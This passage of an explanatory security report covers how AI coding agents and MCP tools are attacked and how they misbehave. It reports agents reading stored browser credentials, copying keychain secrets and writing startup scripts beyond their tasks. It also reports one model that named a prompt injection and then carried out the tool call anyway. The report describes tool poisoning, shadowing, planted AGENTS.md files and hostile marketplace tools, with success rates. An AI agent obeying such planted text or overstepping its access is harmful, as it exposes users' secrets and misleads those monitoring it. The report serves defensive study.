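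Other cases are harder to excuse. In one, a user had started Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts. Claude Code closed the user's browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the entries in Windows Credential Manager, where Windows keeps saved logins. In another, Cursor used PowerShell to write a script into the Windows startup folder, which would have made the script run at every login. Sophos blocked this but could not establish what the script was for.

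Some detection rules are out of date. One, more than five years old, flags a way of formatting text in PowerShell that attackers used to disguise their commands. Agents now produce similar formatting in ordinary work, and Sophos has narrowed the rule.

### What the percentages leave out

Sophos calls the study a "first-pass, short signal dump". It covers one vendor's Windows customers for one week. Sophos gives no absolute counts and no rate for any agent, so readers can't tell from the figures whether Codex sets off more alarms than Claude Code, or how likely a given agent is to set one off. The study also has no comparison group of similar developers who don't use agents, some of whom presumably run odd PowerShell commands too.

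The shares also depend on which rules Sophos has written. Vendors tend to block only actions that look dangerous, and reading stored passwords looks more dangerous than most. The 56.2% therefore doesn't show that agents spend half their time looking for passwords.

The counts behind these percentages may be small. Four rules produced all the blocking credential-access hits, with shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%. The smallest whole numbers that give these shares are 20, 17, 6 and 4, out of 47. For the three categories with published shares of blocking hits, the smallest numbers are 41, 21 and 3, out of 73. The two sets are consistent, since 41 machines could produce 47 hits if a few of them set off more than one credential rule. Larger numbers could give the same percentages, so this is only a guess at the scale. If it's right, about 20 machines set off the rule that GStack triggers,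 and a single popular skill could have shaped the headline result.

The cases are therefore more informative than the percentages, because a few process records are enough to show that harmless agents do these things, but not how often they do them.

### Four origins of the same call

A security product may record the same PowerShell call whether it originated with the user, the agent, the author of an add-on or an attacker. Asking who chose the goal and who chose the method can help distinguish these cases.

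| Origin | Who chose the goal | Who chose the method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's task | The user | The user | A user asks the agent to run a PowerShell backup script |
| The agent's improvisation | The user | The agent | Codex tries bitsadmin after certutil fails |
| An add-on's ordinary instructions | The user | The add-on's author | GStack's browsing skill decrypts browser data |
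| Hostile instructions | An attacker | The attacker or the agent | A planted file tells an agent to install a malicious package |

Agents that improvise can be dangerous even without an attacker. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), an analysis for the security company Intezer, describes an agent that needed its own login token on a Mac and copied every secret in the keychain, the system's password store, into a temporary file to get it. In another case, Cursor copied sensitive process memory with a technique that password thieves use, apparently while trying to fix a bug. The users presumably wanted working software, but the agents chose methods that a careful colleague would have avoided.

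With an ordinary add-on, the developer chooses the method for everyone who installs it, and the user may know even less about it. Someone who installs a browsing skill wants the agent to use websites, perhaps including ones they are logged in to. They have accepted a goal that may require their browser data, but they probably haven't thought about PowerShell decrypting it.

*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes how the security company Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. AGENTS.md is a standard name for files that give programming agents instructions about a project. This one contained an instruction to install an npm package already known to be malicious. Forever Security reported that it stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran, but it couldn't work out how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files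 hijacked both Codex and Claude Code.

The planted file didn't come from a marketplace, as far as anyone knows, but a malicious skill could contain the same sentence. An attacker can also specify only the goal, and the agent may then improvise the method.

It may be hard to tell an intruder from a developer by their actions alone, as a case from July 2026 shows. The security company Elastic examined a Mac on which shells started by Claude Code logged in to a web application through a temporary public address. The same session made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet and installed background jobs to keep that connection open after a restart. An intruder might do all of this to keep access to a machine, but a developer might do it to check an advertising dashboard from elsewhere. Requests for figures on spending and ads fit the second explanation, though Elastic did not rule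 out either.

### What a hostile add-on gains

#### It doesn't need to contain malware

Suppose an attacker wants the keys stored on a programmer's laptop. A conventional malicious package would include code to find the keys and send them away, and a scanner might recognise that code. A hostile skill can instead contain instructions for the agent to read a configuration file and post its contents to a web address. The agent can do both with installed utilities. Oesch and colleagues note that these are typically on an organisation's list of approved programs. According to *Living off the Local Model* (2026), a paper on the misuse of language models built into browsers, defenders have to judge such programs by their behaviour.

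The advantage is real but not new. CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, according to the security news site The Hacker News. Some attackers still use malware. For example, the file in the Downloads folder contained instructions for the agent to fetch a malicious package. Stealing a file takes only a few ordinary commands, but an attacker who wants a lasting presence or a more complicated program may still prefer malware.

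#### A trusted program starts the utility

Security software checks which program started another. Something is probably wrong if a word processor suddenly opens PowerShell, but programming agents open it routinely as part of their normal work. The agent application often also carries its vendor's valid signature, as Claude Code and Cursor do, so the first program in the chain looks legitimate.

Vendors and customers may increase this advantage as they try to reduce false alarms. The Hacker News suggests narrowing some rules for activity that starts from known agents, while keeping the rules on stored credentials strict. Keeping those rules strict matters because a hostile skill runs its commands under the same agent and benefits from any exception the agent has.

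For now, starting a utility from a trusted parent process only partly shields it from security tools. Sophos blocked both download utilities that Codex started. Elastic describes a Cursor session in which endpoint controls blocked an attempt to extract login tokens for MCP servers from a Mac's keychain.

#### The user's rights apply

When an agent starts a utility, it normally runs with the user's rights, just as a local server does, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or find a flaw in the operating system. If the user has turned off permission prompts, the attacker doesn't need approval for each command either.

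Many people turn off permission prompts. Fishbein classed 5.8% of the AI-related alerts in Intezer's data, or about 4,200, as genuine risks that involved no attack. The main problem was agents running without these prompts. In every sample that Intezer examined, a developer was doing legitimate work, but a hostile instruction would also have run without a prompt.

The attacker gets only the rights the agent has, so an agent that runs in a sandbox, or under a separate account without valuable files, would be much less useful to them.

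#### The agent adapts to the machine

An attacker who writes a fixed script has to guess what the target machine will be like. A PowerShell script may fail on a Mac, and a script that uses certutil fails if security software blocks that program. The attacker can write alternatives in advance or connect to the machine and fix problems by hand. With an agent, the attacker can describe the desired result and leave the model to identify the system, find the available programs and choose what to try after an error.

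This advantage is the most distinctive and the least certain. Codex tried several methods to complete a harmless download, but it might not be as persistent with a hostile instruction. The model may recognise the instruction as hostile and refuse. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, never leaked data in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

An agent's persistence can also give the attacker away. Codex was blocked repeatedly before it switched utilities, and each block could have alerted an analyst. Living-off-the-land intruders usually try to avoid attention, which is harder with an agent that keeps trying new methods after being blocked.

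A hostile local server can also start the utilities directly from its own code, bypassing the model. The model then can't refuse, but the attacker has to write an ordinary program and loses the model's ability to adapt. A skill without scripts has no code of its own to run, so it works only if the model follows its instructions.

### Are agents "much more dangerous"?

Zeki Turedi, CrowdStrike's field chief technology officer for Europe, thinks agents make living-off-the-land attacks much more dangerous. In ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’*, he argues that organisations give agents the full privileges of the human user, and that an agent could in theory reach every part of an organisation's technology, while PowerShell can reach only some of it.

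PowerShell also runs with the user's rights when the user starts it, so privileges don't distinguish agents from it. Reach is a better distinction, though Turedi overstates it. PowerShell can contact any online service if the intruder has the credentials, but an agent may already be logged in to the company's mail, documents and code. An intruder who controls the agent can use those connections without finding the credentials first. An agent with a shell but no connected services adds much less.

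The way the attack begins is a stronger argument for Turedi's conclusion. A conventional living-off-the-land intruder first has to get into a machine, perhaps with a stolen password, but an attacker who can get text to an agent may not have to break in. Victims also install malicious software packages themselves, but those packages need code that works on the victim's machine, while an attack through an agent may need only a paragraph of instructions.

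The evidence of actual harm is thinner. ITPro cites CrowdStrike's finding that attackers had exploited legitimate AI tools at dozens of organisations, generating malicious commands and stealing sensitive data. This shows that the threat is real, but not how often such attacks succeed or whether the victims lost more than they would have to the same attackers without AI tools. The article also cites Bitdefender's finding that 84% of major attacks already use living-off-the-land techniques. Attackers evidently do well without agents, so "much more dangerous" is a hard claim to support.

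By contrast, Fishbein's data show few real attacks among alerts involving AI tools. Intezer reviewed about 16.9 million security alerts, of which about 73,000, or 0.43%, involved AI tools. It classed 94.1% of those as harmless activity and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. None of the attacks came from an organisation's own agent. They included phishing emails that used the names of well-known AI companies as bait.

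This is the best available evidence that Turedi's claim is not true today, but Intezer could only review activity that had raised an alert. A hostile skill that made an agent read one file and send it over an ordinary web connection might never have raised one, or an analyst might have mistaken it for routine work. AI-related alerts also rose by 685% between February and June 2026, so a low count of attacks in that period is weak evidence about the years ahead.

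CrowdStrike sells protection against intrusions and benefits if customers think agents are dangerous, while Intezer sells automated sorting of alerts and benefits if customers think most alerts are noise. Turedi's view is common in the industry. In SecurityWeek's *Living off the AI*, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks also describes attacks through agents as the next stage of living off the land. He explains several ways they could work but gives no figures on how often they happen or how much damage they do.

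Turedi is probably right about an agent that has a shell, access to many company services and no permission prompts. A single hostile instruction could do more there than on a machine without an agent, and the attacker would need less skill. But "much more dangerous" goes beyond the evidence as a claim about agents in general. Testing it would require comparing confirmed intrusions and the resulting losses among similar users with and without agents. Sophos hasn't published the number of machines behind its percentages, and Intezer's alert data doesn't include the number of agents that ran without raising an alert.

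## How can the text of a tool steer an agent?

The text of a tool can steer an agent because the model reads it in the same input as the user's request and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. An attacker can put instructions in a tool's description, in the content a tool returns, or in a file in the agent's working folder. The best recent models resist nearly all the poisoned descriptions in the latest large test. They do much worse when the attacker's text looks like ordinary project documentation.

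### One stream of text

Before each turn, the agent application assembles one text for the model. It contains the application developer's standing instructions, the specifications of the connected tools, the user's request and everything the tools have returned so far. Markers show where each part begins, and model developers train their models to give some parts more weight than others. This training makes a model likely to weight the parts as intended, but does not guarantee it.

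An ordinary mail program that displays the words "delete this message" deletes nothing, because its code treats the body of a message only as text to display. A model, however, works out what to write next from everything it has received, so a sentence in an email can affect its next action in the same way as a sentence from the user. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and trace it to applications that combine text from many sources into one context, where the model can't verify who wrote a passage or what authority the writer has.

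In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

Agents need many of the instructions in a tool's text, so the model can't ignore them all. When Claude Code's web tool rejects a local address, the error message contains an instruction to use curl, which Claude should follow. Setup guides and skills are also lists of instructions. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker can write one that appears to. Some designs prevent untrusted text from influencing which actions an agent chooses, but they also restrict what the agent can do.

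### Why descriptions have so much influence

A tool's description reaches the model before any tool runs, and it stays in the context whatever the user asks for. The description is meant to tell the model when to use the tool, what to put in each field and sometimes what to do first, so a hostile instruction looks much like the genuine ones around it.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that the protocol sets no limit on a description's length or content. Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of 12 frameworks, mostly libraries for building agents, and found that none has a deliberate defense against hostile descriptions.

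It is hard for users to notice when a tool's description steers an agent. Claude Desktop shows the tool list only if the user clicks an indicator, and an approval prompt shows the proposed action but not the description that led to it.

Descriptions also have a disadvantage for attackers. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested attack texts that other researchers had written for tool outputs by moving them into descriptions. On a small model, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, these texts worked 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. The paper's explanation is that a tool's output is the newest text in the context when the model chooses its next step, while a description is one entry in a long list, where the model tends to ignore an instruction unless the text connects it to the current request.

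### Four routes in

Suppose a user has connected an agent to one server for weather forecasts and another for email, and asks the agent to send the electricity bill to the landlord.

#### A poisoned description

Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection in a tool's own name, description or parameters. Suppose a weather tool's description says that the tool gives forecasts and that every reply should end with the word "marmalade". An agent with this tool is asked to send a bill. It sends the bill and ends its confirmation with "marmalade", although nobody asked about the weather.

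The attacker must control the text that the weather server publishes about its tools, and the user must have connected that server. The agent doesn't need to call the weather tool. A real attacker would ask for something more harmful, such as the contents of a private file, and the agent would read the file with a tool the user trusts. Sandboxing the weather server wouldn't prevent this, because the server itself never accesses the file.

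#### Shadowing

The weather tool's description could instead contain a rule about email, such as a requirement that all subject lines be in capitals. The agent would then use the mail tool differently, even though the tool works properly and the mail server's publisher has done nothing wrong. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) credits the security company Invariant Labs with naming this technique tool shadowing.

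The attacker still controls only the weather server's text, and the agent still doesn't have to call the weather tool. But the attacker must know or guess what other tools the user has. In a hostile version, the rule would change the recipient of the bill to a stranger. An approval prompt would show the familiar mail tool with one wrong address, which a careful user might catch. The logs would show only a call to the legitimate mail server, so an investigator might examine the wrong server first.

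#### Hostile content in a tool's output

While the agent looks for the landlord's address, it reads an email from a stranger that asks any AI assistant to answer in French. It sends the bill and then reports to the user in French.

This attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it, such as an inbox, a review site or a web page, and doesn't have to run a server. A tool has to fetch the text, but that tool can be harmless, as were the tools that Zhao and colleagues tested in combination. An attacker who does run a server can return hostile text directly, but the agent has to call the attacker's tool at least once.

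#### A planted instruction file

A project's AGENTS.md file might contain an instruction for programming agents to use lower-case file names. To exploit this kind of file, an attacker has to get one into a folder where the user will start an agent, but doesn't need a server or a tool.

A model has some reason to treat a stranger's email as data, but an instruction file is there for the agent to follow. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents treat these files as trusted context by design. NVIDIA's red team built a test project that used a hostile software library. The library wrote an AGENTS.md file that instructed Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave it out of the summary of its changes. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the existing risk from a compromised library. That is a fair point about NVIDIA's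 test, since a library that can write files is already running code on the machine, but it doesn't apply to an instruction file that arrives some other way.

### The file in the Downloads folder

The planted file that Forever Security found on a customer's computer may have come from a web page, though nobody has established this. Common browsers save downloads to one folder without asking where to put each file, so a page can put a text file there without a click. Operating systems warn users before they run a downloaded program, but not when an agent reads a downloaded text file. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration that saved a harmless file this way.

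Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes how Forever Security then tested the file. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it an unrelated task. Before starting the task, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package named in the file. It ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would also run the attacker's command.

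Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real malicious package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. This precaution was sensible and probably had little effect on the results, because the agent had to make the same decision either way.

Claude Code was much harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, which presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network. The change sent Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, through a server they controlled. Claude Code made the change about half the time. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run code on the machine within the same session. The attacks on Codex and Claude Code were so different that their success rates are a poor basis for comparing the two agents. Help Net Security also doesn't report the number of attempts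 or which models the agents used.

The attack works only if someone starts an agent in the Downloads folder. According to Forever Security's data, about half of its customers do this at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions that began there. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent could itself visit the page that saves the file. Forever Security sells software that monitors agents, so its customers may use agents more than most companies do.

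OpenAI and Anthropic bear some responsibility here, because they decide which folders an agent may trust and could exclude one that any web page can write to. The researchers disagree, arguing that the companies have nothing to patch because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. Other vendors have taken a similar view of poisoned descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five vulnerability reports with four vendors, which rejected them all.

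### Early experiments

Within months of the protocol's release, researchers showed that agents with MCP tools could be turned against their users. Radosevich and Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Audit*, got Claude 3.7 and Llama-3.3-70B to plant backdoors and expose keys, using only standard servers. In most demonstrations, they typed the harmful request themselves, so they were testing whether a model would refuse it rather than whether hidden text could steer the model. Refusals were inconsistent, and Claude refused one version of a request but carried out a plainer version while noting the risk.

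Radosevich and Halloran's later demonstrations did use hidden text. The attacker's instructions were in a file that the user had added to a searchable database. The user asked Claude to search the database and act on the results, which made the attack easier. Claude retrieved the instructions, found two API keys on the machine and posted the keys to a company-wide Slack channel. They report no success rates, so the audit is useful mainly as early proof that such attacks were possible.

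#### MCPTox

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of poisoned tool descriptions on AI models. They collected 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and wrote 1,348 test cases with help from language models. Each case pairs an ordinary request with a poisoned tool, whose description they added to the context alongside the server's real tools. They tested 16 models, four of them with reasoning both on and off, for 20 settings in total.

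An attack counted as a success if the model requested one of the server's legitimate tools to do what the attacker wanted. On average, this happened in 36.5% of valid responses, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with reasoning off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, the model had usually ignored the hostile text.

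Poisoned tool descriptions were most effective when they changed the inputs to another tool that the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. These worked 46.7% of the time. Descriptions that attached an extra action to another tool worked 26.7% of the time. Both are forms of shadowing. The third type attached an extra action to the poisoned tool's own function and worked 36.7% of the time. A changed input is probably harder to notice because the agent otherwise does what the user asked.

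These rates overstate the actual harm because they count what the models requested, even if no file left a machine. But they may understate how often the text influenced the model, because Wang and colleagues counted a case as a failed attack if the model called the poisoned tool itself. Such calls made up 18.9% of failures.

*MCPTox* is often cited for its conclusion that more capable models are easier to attack. It has good evidence that reasoning makes a model easier to attack, since turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3, by between 22 and 35 percentage points. The evidence for model size is weaker, because the rate did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

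#### *Breaking the Protocol*

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested whether MCP itself makes attacks more successful. They ran 847 attack scenarios on three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B). In one condition, the tools came from five MCP servers, and in the other, the application called equivalent functions directly. Both conditions used the same attack texts, prompting strategy and simulated network delays. None of the attacks used a poisoned description.

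| How the attack reached the model | Success with direct calls | Success with MCP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file or record that a server supplied | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 points |
| A tool's response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 points |
| One server influencing the use of another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 points |
| A server's own request to the model | No equivalent | 67.2% | |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 points |

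The fourth route in the table uses MCP's sampling feature, which lets a server request text from the user's model. The server can present its own text as if it came from the user. Maloyan and Namiot checked Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and none showed users the difference.

According to the paper's summary, MCP increases attack success "by 23–41%". Those figures are percentage points, and the range excludes the smallest difference in the table, 16.6 points. The relative increases run from about 53% to more than 200%. The overall comparison is also a little unfair if the MCP figure includes sampling, which has no counterpart among the direct calls.

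The experiment is decent evidence that those MCP setups were easier to attack, but weaker evidence that the protocol's design was the reason. Maloyan and Namiot blame MCP for not labelling where text came from and for not isolating servers from one another. But an application that calls functions directly usually puts the results into one context without such labels too. If the model received the same text in both conditions, it isn't clear why it obeyed more often with MCP. Perhaps the MCP software formatted the text differently.

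In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks succeeded 58.4% of the time when one of two servers was hostile, and 78.3% when one of five was. More servers give the attacker more tools to misuse. Maloyan and Namiot also added a standing instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. This lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks only from 61.3% to 47.2%, so the models did not reliably follow the instruction. They also propose an extension to the protocol, which reduced the overall attack success rate to 12.4% in their own tests.

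### Are newer models harder to steer?

One could object that these experiments used old models and that newer ones refuse more often. The latest measurements largely support this objection for poisoned descriptions.

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, tested 18 models in 12 frameworks on 45 attack scenarios, which gives 9,720 combinations. The tools actually ran, and a separate server recorded any stolen data. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid combinations. In 64.9% of those successes, the agent made the call the attacker wanted, but the researchers recorded no contact with the attacker's address. In another 23.0%, they recorded contact but no stolen secret, and in the remaining 12.1% a secret arrived. Confirmed theft therefore occurred in about 2.8% of the valid combinations.

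Attacks worked 0.4% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and 1.5% on Claude Opus 4.8, but 49.7% on Amazon's Nova Pro, which dates from 2024. Opus 4.8 also explicitly refused, citing the poisoned description, in 223 of 530 combinations. That is about 42%, compared with less than 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *MCPTox*. The two tests used different attacks, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

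The framework mattered much less. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the 12 frameworks, a spread that chance could easily explain. Two others did better by accident, such as Pydantic AI, which rejects tools with duplicate names and had a rate of 16.6%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-4.1 leaked far more often in Codex than in other applications. The two findings are compatible because a finished product such as Codex adds its own instructions and permissions, while a framework mostly passes text along.

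Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the hostile text as a prompt injection and then made the tool call anyway. Someone watching its messages might assume the attack had failed.

Progress looks less even in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which studies a way for web pages to offer tools to agents. It compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks that exploited the way pages register tools succeeded at least 94% of the time on average against the newer group, almost as often as against the older one. In five tests of attacks through a description's wording, average success was 0 to 18 percentage points lower against the newer group. But in one of those tests, success against Claude rose from 30% for the older model to 50% for the newer one.

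#### Persistent attackers

Most of these experiments use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can revise a text until it works. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this through a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025, by placing text in emails, files, web pages and tool responses. To win, they had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user in its final answer.

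Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

However, even a 0.5% success rate per attempt is not very reassuring. If attempts were independent, someone who made 200 would have a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas. The publisher of a marketplace tool can also privately test hundreds of descriptions on the same model their victims use, and publish only the one that works.

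#### Text that looks like part of the job

Newer models do worst when the hostile text resembles ordinary documentation. In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute planted a note in a copy of a popular open-source library and asked programming agents to check the library for security problems. The note led the agents to run a program the researchers had hidden there. According to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026), the researchers wrote the text for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged against GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. These later models sometimes noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but still ran it.

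The attack needs a mode in which the agent approves many of its own commands, and The Hacker News gives no success rates, so the report shows that planted text can steer these models but not how often it would. Even so, the attack is hard to reconcile with the idea that Opus 4.8 is nearly immune.

Researchers at Pandex got agents to run their code without using any hostile instructions. Many companies publish documentation for AI agents in a file called llms.txt, and some of these files mention software packages that no longer exist. The researchers published harmless test packages in place of missing ones, then asked agents to build something from a vendor's documentation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that two recent OpenAI models ran the test code at least 90% of the time, and Opus 4.8 ran it 30% of the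 time. This isn't quite prompt injection, since the instructions were genuine but out of date. The result suggests that Opus 4.8 can refuse so many poisoned descriptions and still run a stranger's code because a routine installation step gives it much less reason for suspicion than a strange demand in a weather tool's description.

Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a study that added hostile setup steps to 500 README files, the guides that accompany most software projects. Agents sent private data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases. The researchers also asked 15 people to review three of the files each and flag anything unusual. Many commented on grammar or wording, but none identified the hostile step.

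## How do hostile tools enter marketplaces and spread?

Most hostile tools enter marketplaces the same way malicious software packages do: under a name that resembles a trusted one, through stolen credentials, or as an update to something people have already installed. Agents add new routes because a sentence of instructions can cause the same harm as malicious code, and an agent may fetch that sentence long after the tool was reviewed. These are all supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker corrupts a component that victims install from someone else. Some have caused losses, but the largest published figures come from install counters and a security company's own test.

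### Routes shared with ordinary software packages

#### Lookalike names

A publisher can usually take any name that is still free. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six marketplaces in mid-2025. On npm, they found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differ only in an added part, such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages came from different maintainers. Most of these similar names are probably innocent, since two developers can each name a server after the same service, but an attacker's package wouldn't stand out among them.

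A lookalike extension probably cost one developer about $500,000 in cryptocurrency in 2025. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes the investigation by the security company Kaspersky. The developer, who used the Cursor editor, wanted support for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. Open VSX, a public registry of editor extensions, listed a fake called "Solidity Language" that used the genuine extension's description and logo. The fake had fewer downloads (54,000 against 61,000) but ranked fourth in the search results while the genuine extension ranked eighth, probably because the fake's publisher had updated it more recently.

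The fake extension used PowerShell to install ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-support program, and then used ScreenConnect to bring in malware that steals passwords and wallet data. This is partly a living-off-the-land attack, and it didn't need a language model. After Open VSX removed the extension, another appeared under the exact name "solidity". Its publisher's name had a capital I in place of a lower-case L, which looks identical in Cursor's font.

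Marketplaces for skills also contain hostile tools. In February 2026, someone published a skill on ClawHub that posed as ClawHub's own program for managing skills. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that the skill disappeared the day after Snyk found it, but a variant called clawdhub1 was still available and had almost 100 installations. Koi, another security company, had counted 824 malicious skills on ClawHub by mid-February.

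Attackers can also claim extension names before anyone looks for them. Editors built on the same code as Microsoft's VS Code often use Open VSX instead of Microsoft's marketplace. When developers move to one of these editors, the editor may look up their old extensions by name on Open VSX and find packages from unrelated accounts. According to TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data*, Pluto Security found 150 names that could be misused this way. None of the packages was actively malicious at the time, but many contained changes that made them run whenever the editor started.

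When two tools share a name, the agent application can run the wrong one. Li and Gao connected two servers to Cursor, each offering an email-sending tool with the same name. Whichever tool the model chose, Cursor ran the one from the server listed first in the configuration file. The researchers reported this to Cursor, which classed it as a functional issue.

#### Stolen and abandoned accounts

On the four link-only catalogues that Li and Gao studied, 99% of the servers were in public GitHub repositories. Anyone who gains control of the GitHub account can therefore change the server while its catalogue entry stays the same. The researchers looked for three ways to do this:

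| Weakness | What an attacker could do | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| A GitHub token published by mistake on mcp.so | Use the token to change the owner's server | 9 tokens, 5 of them still valid |
| A link to a deleted GitHub account | Register the free account name and recreate the server | 212 |
| A link to a renamed GitHub account | Register the old name, which ends GitHub's redirect to the new one | 304 |

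The site mcp.so offered developers a template with a space for a GitHub token. The template was meant for one particular server, but some developers filled in their own tokens for unrelated servers, and the site displayed the tokens to every visitor.

Deleted and renamed accounts affected about 1% of the listings on the four sites. Li and Gao didn't take over any accounts or attack anyone, so their figures only measure opportunities for attack. Mcp.so didn't reply to their report about the tokens, but when they repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired.

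#### Updates and dependencies

A publisher can also make their own tool hostile after people have reviewed or accepted it. This is called change after approval, or often a "rug pull."

Automatic updates make hostile changes easy, since npx and uvx can fetch new code each time a server starts. Pinning the package to one version helps, but it may still depend on other packages that change. Song, Shen and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) that an attacker may put the hostile change in one of these dependencies instead of the server itself.

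A server can also change its tool descriptions without changing its code. The protocol allows this, and Li and Gao found that agent applications load the new descriptions without checking them. The change may not appear in a catalogue either, since records in the official MCP registry don't include tool definitions.

An attacker known as TigerJack targeted programmers by making editor extensions malicious after they had been approved. According to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious VS Code Extensions Steal Code From 17K Developers*, the extensions worked properly at first and gathered good reviews. Later updates stole source code, mined cryptocurrency and could give TigerJack remote control of the programmer's machine. Microsoft removed the two most popular extensions from its marketplace, but both were still on Open VSX when the article appeared.

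The best-known hostile MCP server, postmark-mcp, also worked normally at first. In September 2025, a new version of this npm package for sending email began adding a hidden recipient to every message. An approval prompt would have helped little, because the model's request contained only the intended recipient and the server's code added the hidden one afterwards.

### What agents add

A hostile skill can use plain instructions in place of malicious code, which leaves a scanner for ordinary packages little to recognise.

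When a skill refers an agent to a web page, that page becomes part of the tool. If the page changes, the agent may carry out the new instructions within seconds, and the person who installed the skill may never see the page. Many ordinary installers also download files, but a change to a program's online manual has no effect until a person reads and follows it.

An agent may also choose and install tools itself. A person browsing a marketplace may notice a strange publisher name or a misspelt address, but an agent that is missing a program may install whatever its instructions mention. The Pandex researchers relied on this behaviour when they published test packages under names that companies' documentation still mentioned. If a widely used skill or guide refers to a hostile skill, that skill can therefore bring in other hostile components even if it isn't popular itself.

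### What listing sites and users notice

Song and colleagues tested whether listing sites would stop a hostile server. They wrote a weather server that called a second function with almost the same name as the real one, and hid that function far down the file behind blank lines. The function was harmless, but its name and position imitated what an attacker might do. They stated in the README that the server simulated malicious behaviour.

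Smithery, mcp.so and Glama all accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it safe to use. The researchers removed it after the study.

This is better evidence that nobody read the README than that the sites would miss real malware, because the hidden function was harmless and a scanner that looked only for dangerous operations could reasonably have passed it. Still, a site that gives a safety label to a server whose own documentation describes it as malicious probably isn't checking much.

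The researchers then built an imitation marketplace with 13 servers, four of them hostile, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a trip-planning agent. Most participants were developers or researchers, and 18 already knew something about MCP. Fifteen of the 20 chose at least one hostile server.

The participants chose about three servers each. Someone who picked three of the 13 at random would have had about a 71% chance of getting at least one hostile server, so the participants' rate of 75% is no better than chance. They weren't choosing at random, because the task called for particular functions, and one of the hostile servers offered weather information, which is useful for planning a trip. But there's no sign that they avoided the hostile servers.

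The participants did little better after the researchers told them that four servers were hostile and asked them to find those servers. One person found all four, and eight found none. Together they made 23 correct identifications out of a possible 80, although 14 participants had examined the source code. Change after approval was the hardest attack to understand, and only one person could explain how it worked.

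A sample of 20 is too small to give a precise rate for all users, but these people had more experience than most and knew they were in a study. In interviews, 14 said that star ratings, verification icons and similar signals made them more trusting. Nine said they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses. Sixteen thought the marketplaces should be responsible for security.

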